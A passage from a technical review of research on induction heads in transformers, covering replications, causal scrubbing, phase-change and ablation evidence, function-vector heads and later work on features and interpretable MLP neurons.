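with semicolons separating the rows. AB has a norm of 1, while BA is all zeros and has a norm of 0.

The faulty calculation happened to measure something close to induction: how far a later head's query is built from the same directions that an earlier head had written to. It therefore picked out the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads and filtered out most other composition. The corrected diagram shows more composition, including two of the induction heads also relying on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The error affected only this diagram, but the diagram was the main support for the claim that the model had a single, simple kind of composition.

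### Replacing heads with idealized ones

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a replication in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Redwood's two-layer attention-only models reliably developed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. The researchers replaced a head's attention scores with the pattern the theory predicts, then compared how much this harmed the model with how much removing the head did.

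For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, a pattern that attends to the start of the text and to exact matches of the form A B … A recovered about 65%. Allowing for longer matches, A B C … A B, recovered another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter unexplained. The weights were consistent with the 2021 account. The previous-token head's OV circuit copied token information to a new part of the stream, and the induction head's QK circuit translated it back for comparison.

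### Causal scrubbing

Redwood researchers later used causal scrubbing to test the whole circuit in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. In this method, the experimenter states which routes through the model matter and feeds all the others data from an unrelated text. If the explanation is complete, the loss should stay the same.

The researchers measured the model's loss only after tokens where repetition is especially useful for predicting the next token. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads were given an unrelated text. The difference of 0.053 is the heads' contribution, and each percentage below is the share of it that an explanation recovers. In the simple explanation, the induction heads' queries and values come only from token embeddings, and their keys come only from the previous-token head. The researchers tested these claims separately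 and then together.

| What feeds the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds typical outputs of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unaltered | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
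| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account recovered only 35%, and its worst failure was in the queries. One reason is that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token. They change the token's vector in a predictable way before the induction head reads it, so the bare embedding is a poor substitute for the real query. Including these typical outputs raised the figure to 62%.

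Letting the previous-token head and three others run normally recovered the 91%, but this explains little about what those heads do. The other three often attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, an earlier copy of "Democratic" supplies the same embedding as the current one, so the researchers could treat these heads as if they always attended to the current token. This more specific explanation recovered 86%. The last 3 points came from irregularities in the previous-token head. In "I've", for instance, it attends from "ve" to "I", skipping the apostrophe.

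Scherlis's 99% is consistent with the 79% for the keys because Scherlis changed only the previous-token head's attention and left every other route open, while the scrubbing experiment closed the other routes into the keys. The previous-token head can do almost exactly what the theory predicts and still not be the induction head's only source of information.

### Was the richer behaviour expected?

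Olah objected to people citing refinements like these against the 2021 paper. He wrote that the group had always thought induction heads could match longer patterns such as A B C. They chose this model because it was the simplest case of composition they could find, and didn't mean it to be representative. He accepted that the bug had led them to misunderstand the particular heads in this model. He also said that describing a head wrongly is different from the head doing several unrelated jobs. For example, a neuron labeled a golden retriever detector might turn out to respond to floppy ears on several breeds, but it would still be detecting one thing.

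The 2021 paper supports Olah on longer matches. It called K-composition with a previous-token head the "minimal way" to build an induction head, and described models in which another head looks further back. But longer matches explain only part of Redwood's gap. Adding the last three tokens accounted for 14 of the 56 points between Redwood's first explanation and its best one, at least in the order Redwood tried them. Much of the rest came from first-layer heads altering the current token's representation, which Olah's reply does not address.

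The definition of an induction head also matters. *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes a definition based on mechanism from one based on behaviour. The behavioural definition counts any head that finds and copies the right token on repeated random sequences. The 35% figure is evidence against the simplest mechanism, but it doesn't show that the heads fail to do induction.

### Longer matches and a cleaner circuit

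A head that attends to several recent tokens helps match longer patterns. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* describes a two-layer attention-only model in which an induction head works with a head that averages roughly the previous four or five tokens. Together they predict the next token in repeated sequences of two to five tokens. This is consistent with the corrected 2021 diagram.

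A plain average ignores token order, so "New York" and "York New" give the same result. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) avoids this by weighting tokens in powers of three. With two tokens, the current one gets a weight of 1/4 and the one before it 3/4, so the two orders give different summaries. In one of the paper's constructions, one first-layer head summarises the last k tokens, including the current one, and another summarises the k tokens before the current one. The second-layer head then attends to positions whose preceding k tokens match the last k tokens. The paper proves that two layers suffice for any k, even with one head in each. However, its constructions use MLPs and layer normalization, so the theorem does not settle what attention-only models can do.

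When a model has nothing else to learn, it does form the simple circuit almost exactly. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer to give the label of a repeated item in a list of items and labels. They rewrote the weights in terms of tokens and positions and found that one clear pattern dominated each layer. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the current item against what the first had retrieved, and the output layer read off the label. The extra inputs in Redwood's model therefore probably come from heads that have to handle many other features of ordinary text.

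Muşat and colleagues also studied how such a circuit forms in a simplified version of the architecture. They proved that if the weights start at zero and the data is idealized, training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. In experiments, the weights moved far along only three of these directions, one for each part of the circuit.

Under further simplifying assumptions, they proved that the parts form in reverse order. The output weights form first, because even an untrained attention layer returns an average of the context, which contains some of the right label. Matching in the second layer forms next, helped by the faint trace of each item that the untrained first layer leaves at its label. Attention to the previous token forms last. Total training time grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs.

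## How far the findings carry over to full transformers

The induction heads in the two-layer model might have been peculiar to networks with no MLPs. Olsson and colleagues looked for them in 34 transformers, and argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They mainly compared models of one to six layers, trained with and without MLPs. These models had the same width and number of heads per layer as most of the 2021 models, and trained on about 10 billion tokens. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each. They also examined six full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, but had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each.

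Identifying induction heads from the weights was impractical once a model had MLPs, so the researchers used the behavioural definition. They scored each head on random tokens for prefix matching (attending to the token that induction would predict next) and for copying.

### The phase change

The in-context learning score is a model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative when context helps, but the figures here omit the minus sign. In every model with more than one layer, it grew from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4 in a short period early in training, then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically assigns the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it assigns the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, which Olsson and colleagues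 called a phase change. The one-layer models formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

The loss curve has a visible bump at this point. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

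Olsson and colleagues place the change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in their main argument, but at roughly 1 to 3 billion for the small models in their training details. The earlier range overlaps with the scheduled rise in the learning rate, which lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens. The schedule cannot be the whole cause, though, since the one-layer models followed it too and showed no jump.

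The score's final value was about the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models may still get more out of context, because most of their advantage over small models appears within the first ten tokens, and the score subtracts that advantage by starting at token 50.

### Smeared keys

Two things that appear together may share a cause. Olsson and colleagues' main worry was that models might learn to compose layers in general at this point, with induction heads as only one of many results. To test the link more directly, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. In the new models each head's key at position j is a mixture of two ordinary keys:

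k_j(new) = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here α is a learned number, one for each head, and σ maps it to between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 0.2, the key at "car" in "steam car" is one-fifth the original key for "car" and four-fifths the key for "steam". The query from a later "steam" can then match it without a previous-token head.

With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The one-layer result partly answers the worry about composition, because a one-layer model has no second layer to compose with. It shows that induction is enough to produce the jump in a small model. Larger models could still have other mechanisms that contribute as much, and the researchers tried smeared keys only in one- and two-layer models.

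### Removing heads one at a time

The best evidence came from ablation. Olsson and colleagues set one head's output to zero while holding every attention pattern fixed, as in the 2021 test of virtual heads. The ablated head no longer contributes to what later heads move, but it still affects where they attend. The effect of a previous-token head guiding an induction head is therefore attributed entirely to the induction head.

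In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The algebra of these models makes this result easy to interpret. With attention patterns held fixed, removing a head subtracts every term that contains it from the logits, apart from the effects of normalization. The direct path cannot contribute to in-context learning, so the attention heads must supply all of it.

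Removing most of the other heads raised the score. The researchers attribute this to some tokens being predictable both from ordinary word statistics and from context. When the model gets worse at using word statistics, context can contribute more to predicting those tokens, so the score can go up even though the model is worse overall.

The effect of removing a head is harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head may shift the inputs to a layer of neurons and disrupt them, even if the head had no useful role there. An MLP may also use two heads but need only one of them, so removing either has little effect. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from removing the others, and the researchers could not explain why. They ran no ablations on the full-scale models because of the compute required.

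"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" separately rates the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and the evidence that they supply most of it. For small attention-only models, it rates the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLPs, the evidence is strong and causal for the first claim but only medium for the second. For large models, the evidence is medium for both claims and only correlational for the second.

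Some of the evidence that the findings carry over to large models came from individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. One head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number encodes whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These heads seem to apply the induction rule to similar items instead of identical ones, though the researchers could not trace how. Induction heads formed in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the 24- and 40-layer models, where many later layers can process their output.

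### A second mechanism in GPT-2

A model can also perform induction without the circuit found in 2021. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream. Take the earlier example, with "steam" at positions 5 and 40 and "car" at position 6. The two mechanisms differ in what the first head passes on:

1. In GPT-2, an earlier head at position 40 attends to the previous "steam" and copies its *position*, 5, into the stream at position 40.
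2. The induction head builds its query from that position, shifted forward by one, and so attends to position 6.
3. It copies "car", as before.

This mechanism uses Q-composition, whereas the toy model used K-composition. The toy models could not have learned it, because they kept position out of the residual stream. Anyone who searched GPT-2 only for the toy model's weight pattern could therefore miss working induction heads. The behavioural test detects both kinds of induction head but cannot distinguish between them.

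### Induction heads and few-shot learning

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is more specific than a falling loss. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt. Olsson and colleagues noted the two meanings and chose the broader one. Later readers often took induction heads to be the main mechanism of few-shot learning as well.

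*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) offered a rival explanation. Certain heads write a function vector, which summarizes a task such as "give the capital". Adding this vector to the residual stream makes a model perform the task without useful examples. In GPT-J, some of these heads attended to the example answers much as induction heads would, but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

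Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer taught the task. They then inserted a head's average output from unshuffled prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In seven models, none of the top 2% of heads on this measure were in the top 2% for induction. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

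This correlation could mislead an ablation study. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without accounting for it, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy severely. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so studying only the smallest models would have given the wrong impression of the large ones.

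The order was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' own measure, the gap in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this gap more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank with scale. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing heads at random. This last result fits poorly with the 2022 ablations of small models with MLPs, but the methods differ. Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads and let later attention patterns change in response.

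Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, but no function-vector head later became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

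Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by discouraging induction during training. Their method, Hapax, leaves a token out of the loss whenever it completes a pair that has already occurred in the text. After a second "steam", for instance, the model gets no reward for predicting "car" again. This removed 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss, which gives an idea of how much ordinary text rewards induction. They compared two models of a billion parameters:

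| | Ordinary training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random sequences, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever exceed 80% on prefix matching | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy, standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy, correct answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The few-shot figures are averages over 34 tasks that require the model to generate an answer. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. The Hapax model did better when such cases were excluded. A control that left out the same number of tokens at random still repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, so the loss of copying was due to which tokens were left out, not how many.

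The Hapax model acquired its few-shot ability at about the same time as the ordinary model, without a phase change, and it still developed function-vector heads. This is good evidence that few-shot ability does not require induction heads to form abruptly. It is weaker evidence that induction plays no role, because some prefix matching survived. Accuracy was also low in absolute terms, and the main comparison used one training run per method, although two extra runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

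When Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the gap between tokens 50 and 500 using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. The 2022 score therefore seems to have measured mainly the arrival of copying, which explains why induction heads accounted for it so well.

### Whether a head is the right unit

All these experiments assign credit to whole heads. In 2023 Anthropic researchers suggested that heads, like neurons, might be in superposition, with one pattern spread over several heads and each head taking part in several patterns. Their toy model used the two-head solution to "keep … in bay" described earlier. Whether this example shows superposition is open to dispute, because two heads would have to cooperate even if the model had spare capacity.

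The two-head model with signal tokens from 1 to 4 avoids this problem, since one head could have solved its task alone. But neither toy model shows how common such sharing between heads is in a language model. If it is common, removing heads one at a time will understate their combined effect.

### Features in place of tokens

The 2021 analysis described heads by tables of tokens, partly because the researchers had no better method. They can now extract features, which are properties of the text that a model represents as directions in its activations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah restated the framework in terms of features. For a feature X, he wrote prev(X) for "X was present at the previous token" and say(X) for the feature that makes the model produce X. A copying head turns X into say(X), and a previous-token head turns X into prev(X). An induction head with X in its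 query attends to a position whose key contains prev(X), then turns whatever feature is there into the corresponding "say" feature.

This also explains why the eigenvalue test worked in small models. Token embeddings are close to the simple features of the earliest layers, and unembedding directions are close to the "say" features of the last layers. For a copying head, a table between the two should be roughly diagonal and so have positive eigenvalues. In the middle of a deep network, embeddings are a poor substitute for the features in use. The new description also fits the translation head, since X can be a meaning that several languages share. Olah offered it as a clearer way to think about the circuit and reported no new experiments on it.

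Anthropic researchers published a related method for tracing attention in the same month. Suppose the residual stream at position i is a sum of feature directions d_a, each multiplied by its strength f_a(i). The attention score is then, up to scaling,

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) d_aᵀ W_QK d_b

Each term gives the contribution of one feature at the current position paired with one at the source. The same expansion gave 169 terms in the two-layer model, where it used the embedding and head outputs instead of features. The feature version works at any depth, including in models with MLPs, because it takes the residual stream as given and doesn't depend on how earlier layers produced the features. However, it explains only one text at a time, while the 2021 tables covered all texts.

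The team has since given less priority to complete explanations of this kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the previous year from decomposing whole networks towards work likely to help with AI safety within 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved.

### Reading MLP neurons after all

Because MLP neurons are hard to interpret, much of the field trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features, and they traced circuits through the neurons directly. This suggests that training autoencoders is less necessary than it seemed.

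One reason for the change is that researchers now look at what a neuron writes as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to both a password-cracking tool and the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron's output is "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

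Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong diagnosis even for InceptionV1, the vision network that supplied some of the best-known evidence for it. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. A companion paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Its sparsity figures come from one model, in which keeping just the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected experts raised the loss by only 2.9%.

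That result looks less encouraging across a range of model sizes. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, the explanation of a single prediction still gets longer as the model grows.

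Readable neurons already have some practical use. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. But readable neurons do not make path expansion possible for full transformers. Researchers still have to trace a full transformer on particular texts and cannot multiply its weights out into tables, as Elhage and colleagues did for attention-only models.
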